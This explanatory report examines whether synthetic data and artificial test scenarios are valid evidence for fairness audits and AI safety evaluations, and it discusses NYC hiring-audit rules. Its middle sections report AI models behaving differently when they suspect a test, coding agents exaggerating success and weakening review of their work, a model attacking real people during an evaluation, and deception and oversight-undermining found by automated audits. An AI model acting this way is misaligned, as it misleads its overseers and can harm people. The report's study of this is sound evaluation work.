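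When only the disadvantaged group had missing values, the audit found a gap where none existed and understated the gap where it was already large. A model has to handle missing values somehow, and if they are all in one group, how it handles them changes that group's predictions. An auditor can count the missing values in each group, but can't tell from the data that a lender has removed a field without saying so.

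The way the researchers created the large gaps weakens the design. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers reassigned 95 percent of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other. This made the group label almost a copy of the model's prediction, which depends on many fields at once. A real disparity may depend mainly on one or two fields, such as income and neighborhood, and a generator might preserve it better. The figure of under 1 percent may therefore exaggerate the problem. But synthetic data also understated the gaps that the researchers had not altered, so relabeling cannot fully explain the result.

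The baseline interval is also a strict standard. It was calculated from 66,525 insurance records in each split, so it was narrow, and an estimate could fall outside it without misleading anyone. The share of estimates inside the interval is better for comparing kinds of evidence than for judging how harmful an error would be.

### Why other studies report close agreement

Two papers from 2025 reached much more favorable conclusions. The first, *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025), proposes that an auditor receive real data, make a synthetic copy and then delete the original so that hackers cannot steal it. Yuan and Wang tested this on the Adult census data, the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, and medical records of people with diabetes, looking for gaps between women and men.

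Their generator, often called MST, won a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. It calculates how strongly each pair of columns is related, then keeps the strongest links that join all the columns into a tree, with one path between any two columns. It adds noise to the counts for each link and draws new rows from the result. Yuan and Wang made 100 synthetic copies of each dataset, put them through five models, and compared six fairness measures with those from the real data. The average difference was below 0.1 for every model, and they concluded that synthetic data was a good approximation.

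Their detailed results are less reassuring. The table compares the gap in positive predictions between women and men in the real and synthetic data. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average error a useless file would have if it showed no gap on any of the six measures.

| Dataset and model | Real gap | Synthetic gap | Average error on six measures | Average error of a file with no gaps |
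|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.193 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Adult, nearest neighbors | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.131 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

For the random forest on the Adult data, a gap of 19 percentage points almost disappeared in the synthetic data. The average error stayed below 0.1 because several of the other measures were close to zero in the real data, which left little room for error. In four of the five cases, a file with no gaps would also have met the 0.1 standard. That tolerance is also too loose for an audit, because an error below 0.1 could completely hide a true gap of 0.07, the size of the one in the Oxford parole example.

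Yuan and Wang's results are therefore closer to the Oxford results than their conclusion is. They also help explain why the gap is lost. The generator makes the file before the model makes its predictions, so it cannot preserve the link between prediction and group. The gap survives only if the fields the model uses still differ between women and men as they do in reality. The results became more accurate when Yuan and Wang told the generator to keep the direct link between group and true outcome.

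The noise added for privacy probably caused less error than the tree. Andrey and colleagues measured how well MST reproduced a different set of census records. Its error for white men was 7.9 percent with a strict privacy budget of 1 and 7.6 percent with no noise.

The other favorable study, *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), deals with a company that doesn't know its customers' race or sex. It suggests combining the company's records with an outside source, such as a census, that shares a column with them. If both include occupation, the auditor can give each customer a race at random, in the proportions the census reports for that occupation. The researchers simulated this by splitting the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets into two parts with one column in common. They made 18 synthetic datasets and tested a decision tree, a simple kind of model, on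 them.

Many results were very close to those from the real data. For race in the COMPAS data, the best version matched the real disparate impact ratio to three decimal places, and for sex in the Adult data, the best version was within 0.002. Differences were larger for age in the German data. CTGAN reproduced the link between race and income in the Adult data much less well, even though it was trained on the complete table.

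This method keeps far more of the real data than PrivBayes or MST does. In one version, the model's inputs and the true outcomes follow the same combined pattern as in the real records, and only the demographic columns are guessed. The method also adds no privacy noise, but it relies on the shared column accounting for the whole link between the group and everything else. In the lender example, job type accounts for only part of that link, so the method would give a gap of 7 points instead of 15.

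The shared columns in the experiment were unusually helpful. In the Adult data, one was "relationship", which reveals many people's sex through values such as "husband" and "wife". In the COMPAS data, one was the tool's own risk score. Both halves of each dataset also described the same population, whereas a bank's customers may differ from the people in a census. Ramineni and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the separation, and suggest that future work calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the two sources. This would be more cautious than assuming one answer, for the reasons Manski gives about missing data.

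### Newer generators and small groups

Better private generators now exist than PrivBayes, which Zaccour and colleagues describe as state of the art. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a study of models trained on private synthetic data, reports that recent tutorials treat AIM as the leading private generator for tables. The Oxford simulations did not include AIM, which can keep links among three columns at once and does not have to arrange the columns in a tree.

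Andrey and colleagues compared AIM, MST and PrivBayes on nearly 490,000 census records from five US states, in which white people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. For every pair of columns, they measured the share of records that would have to change for the synthetic table to match the real one. With a privacy budget of 1, PrivBayes had an average error of 5.7 percent for white men and 16.1 percent for Black men. AIM roughly halved both errors, to 2.9 and 8.6 percent, but its error was still about three times as large for Black men as for white men.

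Every generator tested was less accurate for Black people, and noise was not the only reason. Even a version of AIM with no noise had errors of 3.2 percent for white men and 12.0 percent for Black men. The generator chooses one set of links for everyone, and the larger group has more influence on the choice. With a loose privacy budget of 100, fitting a separate model to each group cut AIM's error for Black men from 11.0 to 2.9 percent. With a tight budget of 1, it cut the error only from 8.6 to 8.1 percent, because each small group then needed its own noisy counts.

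These figures measure how closely the records match the real data, but they don't show how an audit would turn out. Income models trained on AIM's synthetic data performed almost as well as those trained on real data, so a file that matches poorly can still be useful for some purposes. But larger errors in one group's records are a particular problem for a fairness audit, because it compares groups.

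Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records, have also done fairly well. *Memisis* (2026) compared six generators on data about misdiagnosed schizophrenia. The diffusion model came closest to reproducing the real differences in false positive rates between racial groups and preserved the higher rate for Black men. The experiment used only 1,000 real records and 500 synthetic ones, and the researchers were unsure how reliable the results were for the few Asian and Hispanic patients.

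A synthetic file may also look fair because its generator failed to reproduce the real data. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) compares nine generators. The worst private GAN scored 0.895 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the real data and 1 means no overlap, and its output had no disparity left to correct. An auditor who finds parity in a synthetic file should first check that the file reproduces other known differences between the groups, such as in average income.

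Some generators, such as DECAF, deliberately remove disparities to produce data for training fairer models. Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, found that DECAF offered the best balance of privacy and fairness among five generators, with some loss of accuracy. Removing disparities is reasonable for training, but an auditor who received DECAF's output as representative of the lender's customers would be examining data from which the disparities had already been removed. The auditor therefore needs to know which generator the lender used and what it was designed to do.

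Synthetic data may be better than real data when a group is very small, because the real sample may be too noisy to use and a generator can produce as many artificial cases as the auditor likes. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested this on chest scans and models that detect COVID-19. They compared both a small set of 16,761 real images and a large synthetic set with a reference set of 71,037 real images.

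In groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, the synthetic images gave more accurate results. Their average error was 0.081, against 0.183 for the real images, on an accuracy score that runs from −1 to 1. In larger groups, the real images were more accurate, with an average error of 0.070, against 0.178 for the synthetic images. The synthetic images ranked the groups from best to worst in the same order as the reference set, though only seven groups had enough data for this comparison.

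But the test favored the synthetic images. The researchers trained the generator on 62,829 real images, then included those images in the pool from which they drew both real test sets. The generator had therefore probably seen most of the reference set. An auditor with only the small real set could not train such a generator. Each patient also contributed a series of images, so 1,500 images represent only about 17 people. When a separate program tried to identify which of five age groups a synthetic image was meant to show, it was right about a third of the time, compared with a fifth for guessing. The result is promising for small groups, but it comes from one generator and one dataset of images, and may not carry over to loan applications.

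Producing more synthetic records doesn't provide more information about real people. Suppose the lender fits a generator to 1,000 real applications from each group and produces 100,000 artificial ones from each. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points for the gap. But even a perfect generator has only the information in the original 2,000 applications, for which the margin is 4.3 points. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, warns that standard confidence intervals on synthetic data are unreliable for this reason, and recommends checking data quality separately for each group.

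Synthetic data also doesn't always protect privacy. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was used to train a GAN. Differential privacy limits this risk, but ordinary copulas and GANs don't provide it. A lender that offers synthetic data made with these methods may give up accuracy without gaining the protection it has promised its customers.

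### Repairing an estimate with a small real sample

An auditor can correct machine-made evidence by checking some of it against reality. The best-developed method is prediction-powered inference, named after the paper *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It applies when the auditor has many real cases but people can examine only a few of them.

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of the lender's refusal letters give the applicant a wrong reason. A language model reads 10,000 real letters and finds errors in 8 percent. People then check 200 of the letters, drawn at random, and find errors in 14 percent. The machine had found errors in only 9 percent of those same 200. Its figure was 5 points too low on the letters that people checked, so the auditor adds 5 points to its overall figure:

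8% + (14% − 9%) = 13%

The machine's labels reduce the uncertainty even though some are wrong. Suppose that among the 200 letters, the machine missed 12 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 2 sound ones. The margin of error would then be about 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for the human checks alone. Without the machine, people would have to check about 350 letters to get the same precision.

If the machine's labels are poor, the correction can be less precise than the human checks on their own, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. Its solution is to give the machine a weight, λ, that depends on how good its labels are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the general formula, which in this example is:

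λ × 8% + (14% − λ × 9%)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine labels. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the machine labels are biased. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human checks an auditor needs, and warns that people who treat machine labels as equal to human ones will plan too few checks. Small groups in fairness audits often have few checked cases. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) develops a similar way to combine checked cases with a larger number of unchecked real records.

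All these methods need real inputs. In the example, the letters were real and only the labels were doubtful. If the lender had supplied 10,000 synthetic letters, people could check 200 of them and correct the machine's labels, but they would learn only the error rate among synthetic letters, not whether real letters contain more errors.

Adding a few real records does not make the synthetic ones useful in the same way. Suppose the lender's synthetic file has a gap of 7 points, and a random sample of 200 real applications from each group has a gap of 15 points, plus or minus about 10. The same correction gives 7 + (15 − 7) = 15. The synthetic figure cancels out, leaving only the real sample's estimate and its full margin of error. The machine's labels helped with the letters because the auditor could compare the machine and human labels on the same letter, but an invented applicant has no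 real counterpart.

*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates each synthetic text from a particular real one. If errors in the synthetic version help predict those in the real version, the synthetic texts make the estimate more precise. Otherwise, the method in effect ignores them, at least in large samples. The estimate still depends on real texts that people have labeled, so an auditor with no real records can't use the method.

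With no real records, the auditor needs evidence of how wrong similar synthetic data has been before. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, start with the ordinary confidence interval from the synthetic data and widen it by the errors found in earlier cases where real data was available. Suppose the lender's synthetic file gives a gap of 7 points, plus or minus 1, and that in 90 percent of comparable past audits the synthetic gap was within 9 points of the real one. The widened interval, −3 to +17 points, contains the true gap of 15 but also zero, so the auditor can't conclude that the lender treats the groups differently.

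Tan and Zrnic tried the method on an American political survey, using a language model to imitate the respondents. Intervals calculated as if the imitated answers were real were too narrow and missed the true averages. The method's wider intervals, based on 33 questions from the previous survey, contained the true averages about as often as intended. The method assumes the new case resembles the old ones. A lender that changed its generator, or made several files and submitted the one with the smallest gap, would break that assumption.

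To measure a simple gap between groups, it is usually easier to use noisy totals calculated from the real records, which any lender that can make a synthetic file already has. The auditor can keep the synthetic file for less critical work, such as testing software or deciding what to ask next. If the gap in the synthetic file differs from the gap in the totals, the auditor knows that the generator has distorted it. But the lender supplies both, so this comparison can't expose a dishonest lender.

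## Do artificial test scenarios show how a language model behaves in real use?

A lender that gives auditors synthetic loan applications could give them real ones instead, but a general-purpose language model may have no equivalent set of real cases. Every loan applicant fills in the same form, so a year's applications make a finite list that an auditor can sample. A chatbot's users can type anything, and what they type next depends on its last answer. Before a new model is released, the public has not yet used it, and logs from the previous model record only what people tried with that one.

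The simplest test scenario auditors invent is a single prompt, such as a request for help with a crime. Others simulate a user over a long conversation, or set up a task in which the model works as an agent with invented files, emails and tools. Good scenarios take a long time to write by hand, so auditors often use another language model to write them.

Artificial test scenarios may misrepresent real use because they may not resemble the situations users create, and because the model may detect the test and behave differently. Making a scenario more convincing makes detection less likely, but even a perfectly convincing scenario may describe something that almost never happens.

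### How an automated audit works

Anthropic released a free tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction, which describes the situation to test. For example, the instruction might be to test whether a lender's chatbot will hide a mistake from a customer if a manager tells it to.

A model called the auditor agent reads the seed and creates a scenario for the target, the model under test. It writes the standing instructions that tell the target it works for a lender. It also invents a tool for looking up loan files, and when the target uses the tool, the auditor agent makes up the file that comes back, including the mistake. It then plays the manager and the customer. If the target behaves well, the auditor agent can return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else.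 Finally, another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In the first published trial of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and found cases of deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 seeds. Meridian Labs develops it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

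Petri's scores help auditors compare models and find transcripts worth reading, but they don't measure how often a behavior occurs. A deception score of 0.8 means that the judge found one transcript very deceptive, not that the model deceives 80 percent of users. Rolling back a conversation to try again also makes a behavior appear in more scenarios. If the target hides the mistake in 10 percent of attempts and the auditor agent makes five independent attempts per scenario, the behavior will appear at least once in 41 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.9⁵). Retrying helps auditors find faults, but the 41 percent would be a misleading estimate of how often the target hides the mistake.

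### Scenarios that do not match real use

Suppose the lender's chatbot misleads the customer in 20 percent of staged conversations like this one and in 0.01 percent of all others. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the staged ones, the overall rate is:

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%

If one in 100 resembles them, the rate is 0.21 percent, seven times as high. The test result is the same in both cases, and nobody can tell which rate is right without knowing what customers ask.

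Rates of misbehavior can differ a lot even between two sets of real conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers about 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some came from a public dataset, SWE-chat, and the rest from the staff of Transluce, the non-profit where Zhang works. Zhang used a language model to judge whether the agent had exaggerated its success or weakened the review of its work without permission. The model flagged severe cases of each in just under 2 percent of SWE-chat sessions. In Transluce's sessions, it flagged severe exaggeration in 0.1 percent and severe weakening of review in 0.0 percent.

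The two sets involved different users and tasks, and the models were not randomly assigned to them, so the figures don't show what caused the difference. But even though every session was real, an auditor who saw only one set would have badly misjudged the other. There is even less reason to assume that invented scenarios represent users in general.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, as shown in its written reasoning or internal signals. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

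The 96 percent figure does not show that the model behaved differently. A model may raise the possibility of a test and reject it, or accept it and behave the same way. But if only 4 percent of runs are free of suspicion, an auditor who does 500 runs has just 20 to compare with the rest. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 14 percent, by the same formula as for the lender's name errors. Those 20 runs are also not a random sample, because they probably come from the scenarios that looked least like tests.

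How often a model suspects a test in ordinary use also matters. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each conversation was a test, and searched the original model's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how someone would oversee or grade it. The table also includes simulated use, which replays real conversations.

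| Source of the conversation | Separate copy judges it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy recognized nearly every test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork. In the tests for scheming, the original model mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of cases, but its copy identified almost all of them when asked. An auditor who counts only spontaneous remarks will underestimate how recognizable the tests are.

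Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to changed behavior. Investigators used tools for reading the model's internal signals, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The difference between the 43 and 96 percent figures is meaningless because they come from different tests and measure different things.

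Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested by changing that awareness while keeping the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes such experiments at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Models showed more covert harmful behavior when the awareness was removed and less when it was added. In that case, test results from an aware model would make it look safer than it is.

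A small experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can vary sharply between successive models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a staged task with an opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of peralice's other staged tasks, but it cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

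Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

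These findings may be compatible with peralice's, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" also gives a clue to the test's purpose. Either way, an auditor can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that it always behaves better in tests than in real use. Finding the direction of the error requires an experiment on that model.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers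 advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismisses a bad result because the model "knew it was a test" is relying on the model's judgment about what is real, and Mythos 5 misjudged this in July.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid both problems by building its tests from real conversations. It introduced the idea in December 2025 as "production evaluations" ("production" is the industry's term for live use). Its successor, "deployment simulation" (Williams and colleagues, June 2026), includes a much fuller check of the predictions.

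The method starts with a random sample of conversations that users had with the previous model. OpenAI removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. A language model then grades each answer for known kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI uses the share of answers with a given fault to forecast how often that fault will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same grader on its real conversations and compares the actual rate with the forecast.

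Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. For comparison, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Because these messages were curated for their bad results, they are a demanding test but don't represent typical use.

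The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times, which is hardly better than chance. The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were usually within a factor of two to five. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, a forecast within a factor of five could be anywhere from 2 to 50 per 100,000.

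Before examining the results for GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The prediction was wrong because the simulation's average error was no lower, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 faults. Most of its advantage was in the faults whose rates changed a lot, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. That is still valuable because a developer most needs a warning when something is about to change. The team fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used an improvement to the method made after GPT-5.4's release.

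The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a fault in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again under simulated conditions. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance, but the rates differed for the faults with the largest errors. The team attributes this mainly to differences between the simulation software and the software that serves real users, and has since fixed those differences. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

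Simulating an answer is also harder when the model works as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the share rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

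A forecast and the result can match even when both are wrong, because the same grader measures both. If the grader misses half of all deceptive answers before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as predicted. An auditor should therefore have people check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including answers that it passed.

The set of conversations is also incomplete. OpenAI left out users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models, as well as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts apply most directly to the conversations that remained. Rates may differ in temporary chats, for example, if people discuss more sensitive matters there.

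### Who can run such tests

A model's developer holds the best evidence of how it behaves in real use, which is its conversations with users. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get these conversations because they are private, and it has tested a public substitute called WildChat. This dataset contains anonymized chats from people who were offered free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

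Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write new answers to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of fault rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat estimates also correctly showed which of two models would do better on a given fault 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for faults such as deception rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

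An outsider could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which faults are common. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a fault's rate exceeds a legal limit. The chats are also several years old and come from OpenAI's models, so estimates based on them may be less accurate for another company's chatbot or for agents that do long tasks.

A company that uses a language model may have records of its real use. A lender, for example, can log its customer chatbot's conversations, and an auditor can sample from that log as from the log of loan applications. Transluce did much the same with its own coding sessions. A sample from the lender's log supports claims about the lender's chatbot, which is often what a regulator cares about, but not about the underlying model in other companies' products. To audit the model across all its users, an outsider would need access to the developer's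 logs, on whatever terms the law or the developer sets.

### How hidden choices can change the result

Even if the scenarios are good, the software that runs and scores them can lead to the wrong conclusion. Unlike publishing only the best scores, this can happen when everyone is honest. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented the problem in *Auditing the Audit* by recording the mistakes in their own work.

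They were checking benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. A good safety benchmark should respond to the meaning of a question more than to its form. To test this, they made some edits that changed the meaning and others that changed only the layout or the wording, then compared the effects on the score:

ratio = effect of changing the meaning / larger effect of changing the layout or wording

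If the denominator is below 0.01, the formula uses 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. A ratio above 1 means that the meaning matters more. Suppose changing the meaning moves the score by 0.10, changing the layout moves it by 0.08, and changing the wording moves it by 0.05. The ratio is then 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25, which is a modest pass.

In Li and colleagues' software, one of the layout edits never reached the model. It changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its questions from a different part of the file. For two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, every question that was supposed to be edited this way was identical to the original. A routine check had found almost no such failures because it examined an older part of the software. Failures like this would have made the benchmark in the example look better, because part of the test would have been missing. If all the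 layout edits had failed, their effect would have been zero and the ratio would have risen to 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. If the wording edits had failed too, the ratio would have been 10.

Another program extracted the model's answers from its text, but for one model on TruthfulQA it could read only 44 percent of them and counted the rest as wrong. A layout change that made the answers easier for the program to read would have looked like a change in the model's behavior. While fixing this mistake, the researchers introduced another that made some effects come out as exactly zero, which they noticed only by inspecting the model's raw output.

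The ratio can also mislead when the software works correctly. BBQ tests for social bias, so a fair model should give the same answer when a question swaps one group for another. A low ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the benchmark is broken or the model is fair.

Li and colleagues tested five benchmarks on two fairly small models, and none of the ten combinations met all six of their conditions for a confirmed result. No combination could have passed, because they had not yet fully implemented two of the conditions. The result therefore doesn't show how many benchmarks are sound. It also comes from a case study of one team's software. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) was broader and checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure. It could not always measure the effects of these failures, in some cases because nobody could reconstruct the original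 settings.

Automated audits such as Petri's involve even more choices, including which models act as auditor and judge, how long each conversation lasts and how the seeds are worded. An auditor who receives only a company's final scores can't see how any of these choices affected the results. The company should also hand over the settings, the exact text sent to the model and the raw answers, so that the auditor can rescore a random sample.

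### From test results to claims

Artificial scenarios are good evidence that a behavior can occur. If the lender's chatbot hides a mistake in one staged conversation, and a person confirms it by reading the transcript, the auditor knows that the chatbot can do this under those conditions. The scenario doesn't have to be typical, though a very contrived one may have little practical importance. As with the lender's files, a clean result is weaker evidence that the behavior doesn't occur, especially if the model identified the conversation as a possible test.

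Artificial scenarios are poor evidence of how often a behavior occurs in real use. The Challenging Prompts results suggest that they may not even show whether a new model is better than the old one. To support a claim about frequency, an auditor needs a representative sample of real conversations or a simulation whose past forecasts have been compared with real rates.

Real conversations are much less useful for detecting very rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. A staged test can put the model directly into the dangerous situation, which is one reason developers keep using such tests alongside other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for instance, describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial audits. To estimate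 the risk of a rare harm, an auditor needs to know both how the model acts in the dangerous situation and how often users create that situation. Outsiders can often test the model's behavior themselves, but they usually depend on the developer to learn how often the situation occurs.

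## When do regulators accept simulated or test data, and how well has it worked?

Some regulators accept artificial evidence when real evidence is scarce or would be slow or dangerous to collect. An employer has no records from a hiring tool it has not used yet, and a carmaker can't safely use real children to test whether a driverless van will stop for them. How well artificial evidence works depends heavily on who makes it and whether anyone compares it with reality. New York City lets some employers test hiring tools on invented applicants with almost no comparison to real data. European rules require makers of driverless vehicles to compare their simulators with physical tests, and US government researchers have compared a simulated medical trial with a human one. NIST, the US standards institute, avoids artificial data in its face recognition tests by running developers' software on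 real photographs that it keeps secret.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by the highest one. The result, called the impact ratio, works like the lender's disparate impact ratio. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

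The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, unless there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit. In that case, they may use "test data" instead. An employer about to use a tool for the first time can therefore rely on test data. An employer that does so must publish the reason and describe how the data was generated and obtained. The rule defines test data only as data that is not historical, so the term covers anything from a careful simulation to random numbers.

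The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection deliberately left the details open. Its Q&A document, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that there are no requirements for test data and no set threshold for statistical significance. It also rules out inferring applicants' race or sex from other information. An employer that never asked applicants for their race or sex is therefore not allowed to estimate it, but may be able to publish a result based on invented applicants.

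A small real sample can be more useful than a large artificial one. Suppose a tool has assessed 60 men and 60 women and selected 30 of the men and 24 of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.54 to 1.19. That interval is too wide to show whether the tool favors either sex, but it describes real applicants. An interval from 10,000 invented applicants would be misleadingly narrow, as with the lender's synthetic records. The city could require employers to publish the results for both real and invented applicants.

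*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, which employers and vendors had published in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. In some audits with test data, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. If a computer draws random scores for 1,000 invented men and 1,000 invented women, about half of each group will score above the median, however the real tool behaves. The chance that one group's rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's is below one in a million. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green.

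The audits with real data had problems too. An auditor can pool records from many employers, and an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the pooled result if it contributed any of its own records. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits of HireVue's tools posted by different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer. Pooling may explain this, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell from pooled figures how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants. The median score is also an unrealistic cut-off for many jobs. Suppose half of men and half of women score above it, but the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, which includes 12 percent of men and 8 percent of women. The audit would report a ratio of women's rate to men's of 1.00, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.67.

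In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers calculated how much this could change the results, using much the same method as Manski uses for missing data. If a tool selected 200 of a group's 400 known applicants, and another 100 applicants of unknown race might all belong to that group, its true selection rate could be from 40 to 60 percent. If the best-treated group's rate is 50 percent, the ratio could be from 0.8 to 1.2. Where audits gave the number of unknown applicants, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. If the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

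In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not call the other employers non-compliant, because the law applies only if a tool outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does either, so two companies using the same software can reach different answers.

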